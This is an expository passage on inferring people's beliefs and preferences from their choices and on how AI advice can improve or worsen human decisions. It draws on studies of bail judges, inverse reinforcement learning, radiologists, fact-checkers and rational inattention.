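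To restrict the judge's preferences, Rambachan uses an exclusion restriction, which assumes that certain characteristics affect only what the judge believes. For example, a judge may treat defendants of different races differently out of prejudice, while a defendant's history of missing court dates matters only as evidence of risk. A consistent judge should then apply a single risk threshold to defendants of the same race, releasing those they think are below it and detaining those above it.

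New York assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. This makes it possible to put an upper limit on the risk posed by the defendants a strict judge detains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants of one race with short records, and 10% of those released fail to appear. Even if all the detained defendants would have failed to appear too, the failure rate for the whole group would be at most 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%. A strict judge releases 60% of similar defendants, and 5% of those released fail to appear, which is 3% of the group. The defendants the strict judge detained make up the other 40% of the group, so at most (19 − 3)/40 = 40% of them would have failed to appear.

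Suppose that 45% of the defendants with long records whom the strict judge releases fail to appear. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, their threshold must be at least 45%, because they released this group. It must also be at most 40%, because they detained the people with short records. No threshold meets both conditions, so the judge is making prediction mistakes, however much they dislike detaining people or letting them abscond.

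Rambachan applied this kind of test to judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting whether defendants would appear in court. The true share could be higher, because a judge can predict badly without failing the test. The mistakes came mostly from defendants at the extremes of risk, because the judges' beliefs changed too little between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. These judges had the relevant facts, so their mistakes resemble inference errors more than missing-information errors.

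The result depends on the exclusion restriction. A judge might think that someone who has missed court before deserves to be detained, whatever the chance that they will do so again. The test would then count this moral view as a mistake about risk. Rambachan suggests justifying the restriction by common practice in research, by law or ethics, or by showing how the results change under different restrictions. The New York estimate held under several restrictions. But law and ethics establish only which characteristics a judge should ignore, and a judge might still consider them.

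In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and their co-authors compared New York's judges with an algorithm. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarises their results as showing that simple machine-learning models can predict failure to appear better than judges do, while reducing detention and racial disparities. In the 2018 simulations, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by about 25% without detaining more people, or cut the number detained by about 42% without more failures to appear.

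The main objection to comparing judges' decisions with an algorithm's is omitted-payoff bias. A researcher who scores decisions on one outcome may wrongly conclude that a judge who cares about several is deciding badly. Besides reducing missed court dates, a judge may want to prevent violence, treat racial groups fairly or keep a parent at home with their children. An algorithm that reduces missed court dates could lead to worse results on some of these other goals.

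Kleinberg, Mullainathan and their co-authors answered that New York law told judges to consider only the risk of failing to appear. They also found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. If an algorithm does better on everything a judge cares about, we don't need to know how the judge weighs those outcomes against each other. This comparison can't include outcomes that nobody records, such as whether a defendant lost their job. Rambachan adds that pooling the judges' decisions, as the 2018 study did, requires assuming that all the judges have the same preferences and the same private information.

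A designer who scores a health assistant only on the serious illnesses it catches could wrongly count every decision to stay home as a possible error, even when the person has good reasons to avoid hospitals.

### Learning what people want from what they do

AI researchers face this problem when they want a system to learn a person's goals by watching what the person does. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, where the reward is a score for how good each result is. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour it observes.

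Economists have long used similar methods, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two literatures. A model of a person's behaviour over time needs to specify their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they care about the future. Rawat and Rust count 11 unknown numbers in a problem with only two situations and two actions, and the person's choices fix only 2 of them. They also show that two sets of rewards can predict the same behaviour in familiar circumstances but different behaviour when circumstances change. So an assistant could correctly predict that A will stay home tonight and still be wrong about what A would do after learning the true risk.

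Inferring preferences from choices can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps researchers estimated people's route preferences from 110 million trips and used the results to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Most drivers know roughly how long their usual routes take, so their choices are a fair guide to what they want. People with an unusual headache are much less well informed about their options, so their choices are a weaker guide.

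Choices can mislead even when a person knows all the facts. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and had limited how many they ate by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects how quickly these run out and orders large ones. It predicts the owner's behaviour well but gives them something they don't want. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that more data won't solve this, because better predictions of what someone will eat don't tell us what they would choose on reflection. Working that out requires a theory of how what people want affects what they eat.

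### Any goals fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a very general version of this claim. They describe a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. They suppose that an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching longer would add nothing.

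Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces the behaviour from the reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Someone who goes to hospital with a headache might therefore want to be well, or want to be ill and be very bad at achieving it, or want nothing at all and go out of habit. An assistant that doesn't know which is true could serve the person very badly. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence leaves it with at least half the worst possible shortfall.

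Occam's razor, the usual practice of preferring simpler theories when many fit the same facts, does not rule out these silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. Any explanation that fits must be able to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The explanations "wants nothing and does this" and "wants exactly to do this, and succeeds" are each only a few symbols longer than that program, so they are among the simplest available.

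Occam's razor also gives only weak grounds for rejecting explanations that reverse both a person's goals and how they pursue them. A person who wants health and pursues it sensibly behaves just like one who wants illness and does the opposite of whatever would bring it about. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes one gives a program that describes the other. A strict preference for shorter programs would favour the version without the extra signs, but only by a tiny margin, and in another programming language the reversed version could be shorter.

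Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones. It would have to include the strength of every bias and the reason irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, for example in Allais's lotteries, and nobody has found a simple formula that settles the disagreement.

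The claim that the sensible explanation is not among the shortest is open to doubt. If human brains work by combining something like goals with something like planning, the shortest program for human behaviour might contain both, and the sensible explanation would then be one of the shortest. Being complicated doesn't count against an explanation when the behaviour is complicated too. But brains may have no part that corresponds to a reward, and then the shortest program would not divide neatly into what a person wants and the mistakes they make.

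The theorem does not rule out working out what other people want, which we do every day, often agreeing about the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that we could not have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. In a follow-up, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that a short assumption can pick out a very complicated set of goals. For example, if we can read an artificial agent's code and find one part that scores situations and another that uses those scores to choose actions, we might assume that the scores are the agent's goals, however long the code is. Nobody can read a human brain like this, so an assumption for people would need to include much more about how people work.

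Modest assumptions rule out the silly explanations. If we assume that people would rather be well than ill, we can reject the idea that someone stays home in order to get worse. But this doesn't help us distinguish A from E, who both want to be well, reason correctly from what they believe, and differ only in a probability and a weight. No general truth about human nature makes a person who stays home more likely to have the wrong probability of 1% than the low weight of 80. This is the difficulty that matters most for an assistant. It is less dramatic than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it remains even under assumptions that nearly everyone would accept.

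### When uncertain decisions reveal preferences

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people's goals can be easier to learn when they make decisions without knowing what will happen. Nearly everyone would let a traveller go home after a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so we learn nothing about the person who makes that decision. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, one official will order quarantine and another won't, depending on how they weigh freedom against public health.

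Laidlaw and Russell study choices between two actions, one of which will turn out to be correct. They show that the four possible losses reduce to a single number *c*, which is the threshold in the doctors' model (2.5% for the headache). An observer who knows the risk in each of many cases can therefore look for the risk level at which the person starts to act. If a doctor treats everyone whose risk of a heart attack is above 10% and nobody below, missing a heart attack must matter to that doctor nine times as much as treating someone unnecessarily. The informative cases are those near the threshold, and the number of cases an observer needs grows in proportion to the precision they want.

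The method also works for some people who don't choose as well as possible. For example, a doctor may ignore a test result and make the best decisions they can without it. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, they can still recover *c* exactly. Under some further mathematical conditions, they may be able to recover it even if they know only a range of possibilities for what the doctor ignores. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes more generally that if we know how a person behaves and how they depart from rationality, we can deduce what they want.

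The method depends on the observer and the decision-maker both knowing the true probabilities. Suppose A always thinks headaches are a fifth as dangerous as they are. A goes to hospital when the risk seems to be 2.5% but is really 12.5%. An observer who assumed that A knew the true risks would calculate a *c* of 12.5%, conclude that A gives late treatment a weight of 10/0.125, or 80, and mistake A for E.

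### Assistants that allow for a limited user

An assistant that misreads someone in this way will be sure of the wrong goal. Benavoli and colleagues study an assistant that learns a person's preferences from their choices and can either act or leave the decision to them. If the person is boundedly rational, the assistant will stay under their control only if it tracks its uncertainty about what they want. An assistant that settled on a weight of 80 for A would have no reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that people sometimes can't rank two options, and that if an assistant forces them to pick one, they may answer differently each time and look irrational when they aren't.

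In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026), an assistant suggests changes, such as edits to a program, which the user accepts or rejects. The user may reject a large change that is exactly what they want because it is too hard to check, though most assistants would treat the rejection as a sign that the user didn't like it. In the paper's model, the chance of acceptance depends on how much the change is worth to the user minus how hard it is to evaluate. A change worth 3 with a difficulty of 4 has the same chance as one worth 1 with a difficulty of 2, so the assistant can't tell from a single rejection which case it is facing.

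When a user rejects a large step, the assistant can learn more about why by suggesting a smaller one in the same direction. If the user accepts it, they probably rejected the large one because it was hard to check. Zhu and colleagues found that an assistant learns most about this difficulty from proposals the user will probably reject, so an assistant that always suggests what the user is most likely to accept learns more slowly.

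In one simulation, the assistant had five chances to guide a user along a path that split into four branches, only one of which led where the user wanted to go. When distant suggestions were hard to evaluate, an assistant that planned ahead succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for the best alternative that did not know the user's characteristics. Planning ahead brought no gain when suggestions were easy to evaluate. The simulated users followed the same model of acceptance and rejection that the assistant used, so the results show what such an assistant could do if real people behaved like the model, which is a strong assumption. The model also leaves out false beliefs about what a change would do, so a person who rejects a good edit because they wrongly think it will break the program would look like someone who doesn't want it.

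### Telling the two people apart

A and E do behave differently when someone asks them the right questions or changes the right things.

| | A (believes 1%, weight 400) | E (believes 5%, weight 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to hospital when the loss from going is below | 4 | 4 |
| Says how many in 100 such headaches are serious | 1 | 5 |
| After learning the true risk, goes when the loss from going is below | 20 | 4 |
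| Accepts a stated risk of late treatment, to avoid an evening with a loss of 10, up to | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Asking people what they believe is an imperfect way to identify their error. They may not have a number in mind, and those who do may adjust it to justify a decision they have already made. Asking can also change what people do. For example, someone who had never thought of the danger may go to hospital because they were asked about it.

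Economists often prefer bets, because people then lose something by giving a false answer. We could offer someone a choice between a prize if their headache turns out to be serious and a lottery ticket for the same prize, and raise the ticket's chance of winning until they find the two equally attractive. That chance should equal the probability they give to the headache being serious. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) uses such choices to prove that behaviour can reveal both preferences and beliefs. Choices between certain outcomes show how much people value each outcome, and choices between an uncertain option and a series of lotteries then show what they believe.

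However, state-dependence is a problem for bets too. Suppose someone believes their risk of serious illness is 5%, but the prize would be worth only half as much to them if they were seriously ill. They would find a bet that pays if they are ill as attractive as a ticket with about a 2.6% chance of winning the same prize, so we would underestimate their belief by nearly half. It would be better to let them bet on how many out of 100 strangers with the same headache had a serious cause. The strangers' health doesn't affect what the prize is worth to them, although they may think their own risk is different from the strangers'.

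Another route is to model how people pay attention and use the model to infer their beliefs and preferences from their choices. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that in one such model a researcher can in principle recover people's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. Recovering their full preferences is hardest when the researcher doesn't know their prior beliefs, and an assistant usually doesn't know them either.

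Telling people the true risk and watching what they do is simpler and helps the people who needed the fact. But someone who still stays home may have rejected the figure, perhaps because they think it applies to older people. An assistant can find out by asking what they now think their own risk is. If the answer is still 1%, explaining where the figure comes from is more useful than repeating it.

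An assistant could also ask about choices that state the probabilities, such as whether the person would rather spend the evening in hospital or accept a 5% chance of late treatment for something serious, and then repeat the question with 10%. Here A refuses any risk above 2.5%, and E accepts up to 12.5%. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), choices between lotteries with given probabilities are enough to work out someone's utilities, provided that the lotteries are varied enough and that the person, though sometimes mistaken, chooses the better option more often as its advantage grows. But answers about imaginary illness may not match what people do when they are in pain, and people who judge small probabilities badly may treat 2% and 5% as much the same.

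Researchers can instead choose tasks in which everyone wants the same thing. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. If winning a game is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0, researchers can use a server's choice of direction to estimate how likely the server thinks each direction is to lead to a win. Caplin and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces was similar, because the bonus rewarded accurate estimates. This approach suits laboratories and sports better than medicine, where people want different things.

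### Options that are worse whatever happens

Sometimes a person chooses a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another in every state of the world. Nobody needs to know the person's beliefs to identify the worse option, because no probabilities could make it better on average.

Health insurance in the United States provides real examples. The premium is what a person pays for insurance whether or not they fall ill, and the deductible is how much of their medical bills they must pay before the insurer starts to contribute. Suppose, with invented figures, that two plans are the same except that one has a $1,000 deductible and the other has a $500 deductible and costs $600 more in premiums. The lower deductible can save at most $500, so the second plan always costs more over the year, from $100 more for a very ill person to $600 more for a healthy one.

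*Choose to Lose* (2017), by the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, examined the health plan choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm. The many plans on offer differed only in premiums and in how much of the medical bills the employee paid. Nearly every low-deductible plan was dominated by an otherwise identical high-deductible plan. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and the excess cost came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Low-income employees were more likely to choose dominated plans, and most employees did not move to a cheaper plan the next year.

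Neither wrong beliefs about their health nor a strong dislike of risk can explain the employees' choices, because the dominated plans cost more whether an employee was healthy or ill. An economist who assumed that the employees understood their plans would have concluded that they were extraordinarily afraid of large bills, and might have recommended more insurance.

Dominance rules out only explanations based on what was compared, which here was total cost over a year. An employee with no savings might prefer paying $50 more each month to risking a sudden $1,000 bill in January, which could be a sensible reason to choose the lower deductible. This is the omitted-payoff problem again, and it is a particular concern for employees with low incomes. In experiments with hypothetical choices, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor found that neither the size of the menu nor an informed preference for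 avoiding high deductibles was the main reason people chose dominated plans. The employees mostly seemed not to understand how the premium and the deductible combined.

An assistant could help by adding up the two costs for a healthy year and a bad one. It would not have to estimate the employee's chance of illness or their attitude to risk, though it should ask whether they could pay a $1,000 bill. This shortcut would not work for the person with the headache, because staying home is better when the cause is harmless.

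## How accurate advice can make decisions worse

An assistant that can't tell why someone is staying home can still give them an accurate estimate of the risk and leave the decision to them. The person then has to combine the estimate with what they already know and decide how much more checking to do, and either step can leave them worse off than if they had never asked. An ideal reasoner who got the advice without effort or expense would not face this danger, because they could ignore any advice they didn't find useful.

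### What a signal is worth

The value of information is how much a signal lowers expected loss when the person uses it as well as possible:

value of a signal = lowest expected loss without it − lowest expected loss with it

In an invented example, a health app flags 90% of serious headaches and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 people with the sudden headache, 50 have a serious cause, and the app flags 45 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 people whose headaches are harmless. A flagged person therefore has a 19% risk of a serious cause (45 in 235) and should go to hospital. Someone without a flag has a risk of about 0.65% (5 in 765), which is below the 2.5% threshold, so they should stay home.

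If everyone follows this plan, the 235 trips to hospital bring a total loss of 2,350, and the 5 serious cases that the app misses bring 2,000. The average loss is 4.35, compared with 10 for going to hospital without any signal, so the app is worth 5.65. The omniscient benchmark is an average loss of 0.5, so a perfect app would be worth 9.5.

The app is less useful to someone who already knows to check for a stiff neck. Checking the neck alone lowers the expected loss to 6.3. If the app's mistakes are unrelated to whether the neck is stiff, a person with both signals should go to hospital if either is present, which gives an expected loss of 4.31. The marginal value of the app's advice, meaning how much it reduces this person's expected loss beyond checking the neck alone, is only 1.99.

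Advice can also be worth more to someone who already has other information than it is on its own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and they use different evidence. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both do, the chance is 83%. If treatment makes sense only for patients who are more likely ill than not, one opinion alone can never justify it, but the two together can. An AI system's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a particular person.

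The value of a signal also depends on the losses, and people who misvalue an outcome may gain nothing from an accurate one. Someone who feels the harm of late treatment as 40 instead of 400 puts the expected loss from staying home at 7.7 even after a flag (about 19% of 40). This is less than the loss of 10 from going to hospital, so they always stay home, and their actual expected loss remains 20. A flag changes the decision only for people who give the harm a weight above about 52. Person B, who gave it 150, now goes to hospital when the app shows a flag, and B's expected loss falls from 20 to 4.35. The app doesn't correct B's low weight, but a flag raises the estimated risk enough that B goes anyway.

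### Free information and the ideal reasoner

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free information never raises an ideal reasoner's expected loss. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Someone who will see whether there is a flag can choose any plan that says what to do in each case. One such plan is to do the same thing in both, and that includes whatever they would have done without the app. Having more plans to choose from can't make the best one worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state must raise total income at least as much. In the notation used for the benchmarks, with *x* for what the app shows:

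Σₓ min Σₛ P(*s*, *x*) × L(*a*, *s*) ≤ min Σₛ P(*s*) × L(*a*, *s*)

On the left, the person chooses an option after seeing *x*, and on the right, before seeing it. The omniscient benchmark is lower than the rational one for the same reason.

The statistician David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision when we could produce the second by adding random noise to the first. For example, if we randomly deleted about 11% of the app's flags and randomly flagged about 3% of the people without one, the flags would appear in 80% of serious headaches and 20% of harmless ones, just like a stiff neck. An ideal reasoner with any set of losses would therefore do at least as well with the app as with the stiff neck.

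Good's theorem assumes that getting the information takes no money, time or other resources and does not affect the facts that matter to the decision. It also assumes that the person chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and knows in advance that they will do both.

Some philosophers have questioned whether even an ideal reasoner should always look at available evidence. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand has 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position, so if it points at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. Suppose they can bet on even or odd, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. After looking, they will always buy the losing bet, so they would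 have done better not to look. Whether this is possible depends on whether a person can have evidence without knowing what that evidence is, which philosophers dispute.

*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities. Wheeler defends the rule that people should never refuse free information, and thinks that the information in the supposed exceptions is not really free. These cases matter little for the headache app, because a flag is easy to see. The premises that often fail in practice are that people use advice well and that information is free.

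### The behavioural penalty

Amin and colleagues divide the effect of advice on an imperfect user into two parts:

improvement = marginal value of advice − behavioural penalty

The behavioural penalty is the value a person loses by using the advice imperfectly. Amin and colleagues prove the formula for losses such as squared error. For squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the best estimate they could have made. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the advice makes the person's decisions worse.

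This can easily happen with the headache app. About four in five of its flags are false alarms, so a user may start to ignore them. Suppose someone correctly stays home whenever there is no flag, but also stays home after half of the flags. Their expected loss is about 12.2, compared with 10 if they had no app and always went to hospital. The behavioural penalty of about 7.8 is larger than the 5.65 the advice was worth. The app does harm overall once this person ignores more than about 36% of its flags, because they still stay home whenever there is no flag.

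The formula compares the assisted person with someone who already makes the best use of what they know, which many people don't. Someone who always stayed home before getting the app had an expected loss of 20, so they do much better with the app even if they ignore half the flags. Advice can therefore help a person by more than its value of information if it also corrects a mistake they were already making.

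### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the error of treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they rest on the same source. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a certain disease, and a positive blood test is four times as common among people who have the disease as among people who don't (a likelihood ratio of 4). A positive test multiplies the odds of disease by 4, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%.

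The doctor then consults an AI system that has seen the same blood test and nothing else, and it also reports that the disease is more likely than usual. A doctor who takes this as a second piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, or 64%. If treatment makes sense above 50%, the doctor will now treat a patient who should not be treated. The test and the AI system were both as accurate as the doctor thought, but the doctor wrongly treated them as independent.

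Chatbots make this mistake easy because their answers often use facts that people have told them. Imagine someone whose medical history raises the risk that their headache is serious from 5% to 10%. They find that their neck isn't stiff, which is four times as common with harmless headaches as with serious ones, so the risk falls to 2.7%. This is still just above the threshold, so they should go to hospital. But if they tell a chatbot that their neck isn't stiff and it replies that this is reassuring, they may count the same fact twice, estimate the risk at 0.7%, and stay home.

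Amin and colleagues model this overlap with a person and an AI system that each have some clues from a common pool about an unknown quantity. Each averages their clues to form an estimate. Suppose the person has six clues, which lower the average squared error of their estimate from 1 to 0.5. The AI system has three clues of the same kind, two of which the person already has.

| | Average squared error |
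|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0.667 |
| Person alone | 0.500 |
| Person who allows correctly for the overlap | 0.483 |
| Person who treats the AI's estimate as independent | 0.507 |

The person does slightly worse with the AI system's estimate than without it. If all three clues had been new to the person, treating them as independent would have been correct, and the error would have fallen to 0.4.

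In the model, when the person already has less than half of the AI system's clues, advice helps even if they ignore the overlap completely. When they have more than half, a weak system does harm and a stronger one helps. With two-thirds overlap and the numbers above, the system has to be at least two-thirds as precise as the person to avoid doing harm. Once the overlap passes 75%, an assisted person never does better than both the person alone and the system alone, however good the system is.

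Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves and people continue to double-count, the system eventually does better alone than with a person. An ideal reasoner would always add something, because they could separate what is new from what they already knew. One remedy is to train AI systems to predict what people miss. An assistant that lists the facts behind its estimate should also help, because the person can then see that the estimate already includes the stiff neck.

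### Radiologists and an AI that reads X-rays

The best evidence that professionals make this mistake comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition. Some radiologists assessed the same patient under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between assessments.

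The AI system, published in 2019, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and didn't use the clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the image and the history. By this standard, the AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of the system's estimate and a participant's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

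Seeing the AI system's estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their answers 18.3% closer to the AI system's. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their error, by 4.0%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists who saw the AI system's estimate did better than those who did not when the system was confident that a condition was absent, but worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Advice also improved the performance of radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened that of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal reasoner would have done at least as well with the estimates as without them in every group, so the radiologists were not using the estimates as the theorem requires.

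Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave a weight of 0.88 to their own judgement and 0.26 to the AI system's evidence, where 1 is the correct weight for each. The radiologists also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. Giving the AI system too little weight can't explain the harm, because someone who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, and so never does worse than with no advice.

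Treating the two as independent can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who has studied the image puts the probability at 50%, and the AI system puts it at 31%. A radiologist who treats the AI system's estimate as new evidence will raise their own, because 31% is well above 10%. They would go up to 80% if they gave that evidence full weight, and to about 59% if they gave it a weight of 0.26. But the AI system assessed the same image and gave a lower probability than the radiologist did, which is usually a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI system's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the estimates of the radiologists in the study on average, while the best use of the evidence would have lowered them.

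The study measured accuracy against the judgment of five experts, who could be wrong, but the results were similar when the researchers defined the standard in other ways or left out ambiguous cases. The participants had also seen 50 examples of the AI system's output beforehand, and few thought the system inaccurate. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists learn to correct these errors, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI system alone.

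### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

The harm in radiology depended on the radiologist and the AI system looking at the same information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a task where the person and the AI had much less information in common. They asked people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI model, GPT-4o, could not. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning a $20 prize.

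In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI model's estimate of the probability that each was true. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the model. They did better than the model when it was unsure, getting 62% right where it put the probability at 50%. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

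The researchers used these results to design five ways of dividing the work and predict how each would perform. They then tested all five on new participants.

| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI model's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimates | 72.3% |
| People, shown one of three rounded estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI model when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |
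| The AI model when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |

Advice improved these people's performance by 3.4 percentage points on average, but the experiment shows how much of its value people can lose. The participants had the AI model's estimate, their own knowledge and a search engine, and still did worse than the model alone. When the model decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest added almost nothing.

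At least 7.7% of the participants' errors came from combining the evidence badly, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they reported as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave to the AI model would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, had judged their own ability about right but given the AI system too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. This is a guess based on only two experiments.

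In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers combined their estimates of how people respond to advice with the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, a better model with web access. The model alone got 86.4% right. The researchers predict that people who see its estimates and make every decision themselves would get 83.0% right, far more than the original participants but still less than the model alone.

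### Advice that stops people checking

People can also use advice perfectly and still make worse decisions, because the advice changes how much they find out for themselves. Economists study this with the theory of rational inattention, which began with the work of Christopher Sims. The theory assumes that people choose how much to learn, weighing the benefit of a better decision against the cost of attention. The usual measure of the cost is the expected fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a set of probabilities is their Shannon entropy:

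uncertainty = −Σ P(*s*) × log P(*s*)

Someone who thinks two causes are equally likely has an uncertainty of 0.69, measured as entropy with natural logarithms. If they instead thought one of the causes had a 5% chance, their uncertainty would be 0.20, and they would do less to find out for certain.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, apply this theory to a doctor who gets advice from an AI system and then decides whether to investigate further. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30% of patients who are mildly ill, 3 for the 10% who are severely ill, and −3 for the other 60%, whom it harms. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

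Without advice, treating everyone would do more harm than good, so the doctor investigates. The resulting decisions have a gross value of 0.364 per patient, which measures their quality before subtracting the effort of reaching them. Subtracting 0.244 for the effort of investigating leaves a net value of 0.120.

Now suppose that an AI system identifies every severely ill patient without error, and the doctor treats them immediately. Each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being mildly ill, and finding out which ones are is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor sends them all home. The gross value falls to 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. The doctor doesn't investigate anyone, so the net value is also 0.300, two and a half times what it was before.

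The probabilities of treatment that the model implies show where the gross loss comes from.

| | Share of patients | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 30% | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severely ill | 10% | 86% | 100% |

Without advice, a single investigation could find both severely and mildly ill patients, and the chance of finding a severe case helped to justify it. Once the AI system has identified the severe cases, the smaller benefit of treating the mildly ill is not enough to justify investigating the remaining patients. The mildly ill therefore lose their chance of treatment, even though the advice is correct about every patient. Something similar could happen at home if an app reliably ruled out one dangerous cause of headaches and people stopped looking for signs of another.

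Chen and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of attention costs, accurate advice never lowers gross value when there are only two states, whatever the options and payoffs. The headache example has only two states, serious and harmless, so the problem appears only when we treat the causes as separate states. With three or more states, the harm may be small. In another of their examples, which has four categories of patient, gross value falls by only 0.6%.

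Better advice doesn't always reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice lowers gross value, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative such that gross value falls before it rises. People still check for themselves when advice is weak, and they don't need to when it is perfect. In between, advice can be good enough that people stop checking but not good enough to replace what they would have found. Making advice easier to understand can lower gross value for the same reason.

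Neither experiment directly tests this model, but both measured effort. Fact-checkers who saw the AI model's estimates put in 9% to 11% less effort, measured by time spent, clicks on a search link and reported use of other sources. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time when the AI model rated a statement as certainly true than when it put the probability at 50%. Their own judgement got slightly worse, but the advice more than made up for it. That fits Chen and colleagues' result, since each statement in the experiment is either true or false. The radiologists spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had AI estimates, so there is no sign that the estimates stopped them checking.

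### Who bears the loss

When the person deciding also lives with the result, a fall in gross value like the one in the treatment example is not a harm. Someone deciding how to treat their own headache both does the checking and suffers the illness, so a net value of 0.300 is better for them than 0.120. They have reasonably accepted slightly worse decisions in return for much less effort.

This conclusion depends on how the effort of paying attention is measured. Chen and colleagues prove that under the Shannon measure, advice never lowers net value. They also give an example with a different measure of uncertainty in which advice lowers both gross and net value, so advice can leave even a person who bears every consequence worse off.

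When a doctor decides for a patient, the doctor saves effort but the patient lives with the outcome. Patients in the example lose 0.064 each on average, a fall of 17.6%, and the entire loss falls on the mildly ill. The doctor has made no error and may see the advice as a success, because the work is easier and no severe case goes untreated. The same is true of a loan officer deciding for an applicant, or a content moderator deciding whether to remove someone's post.

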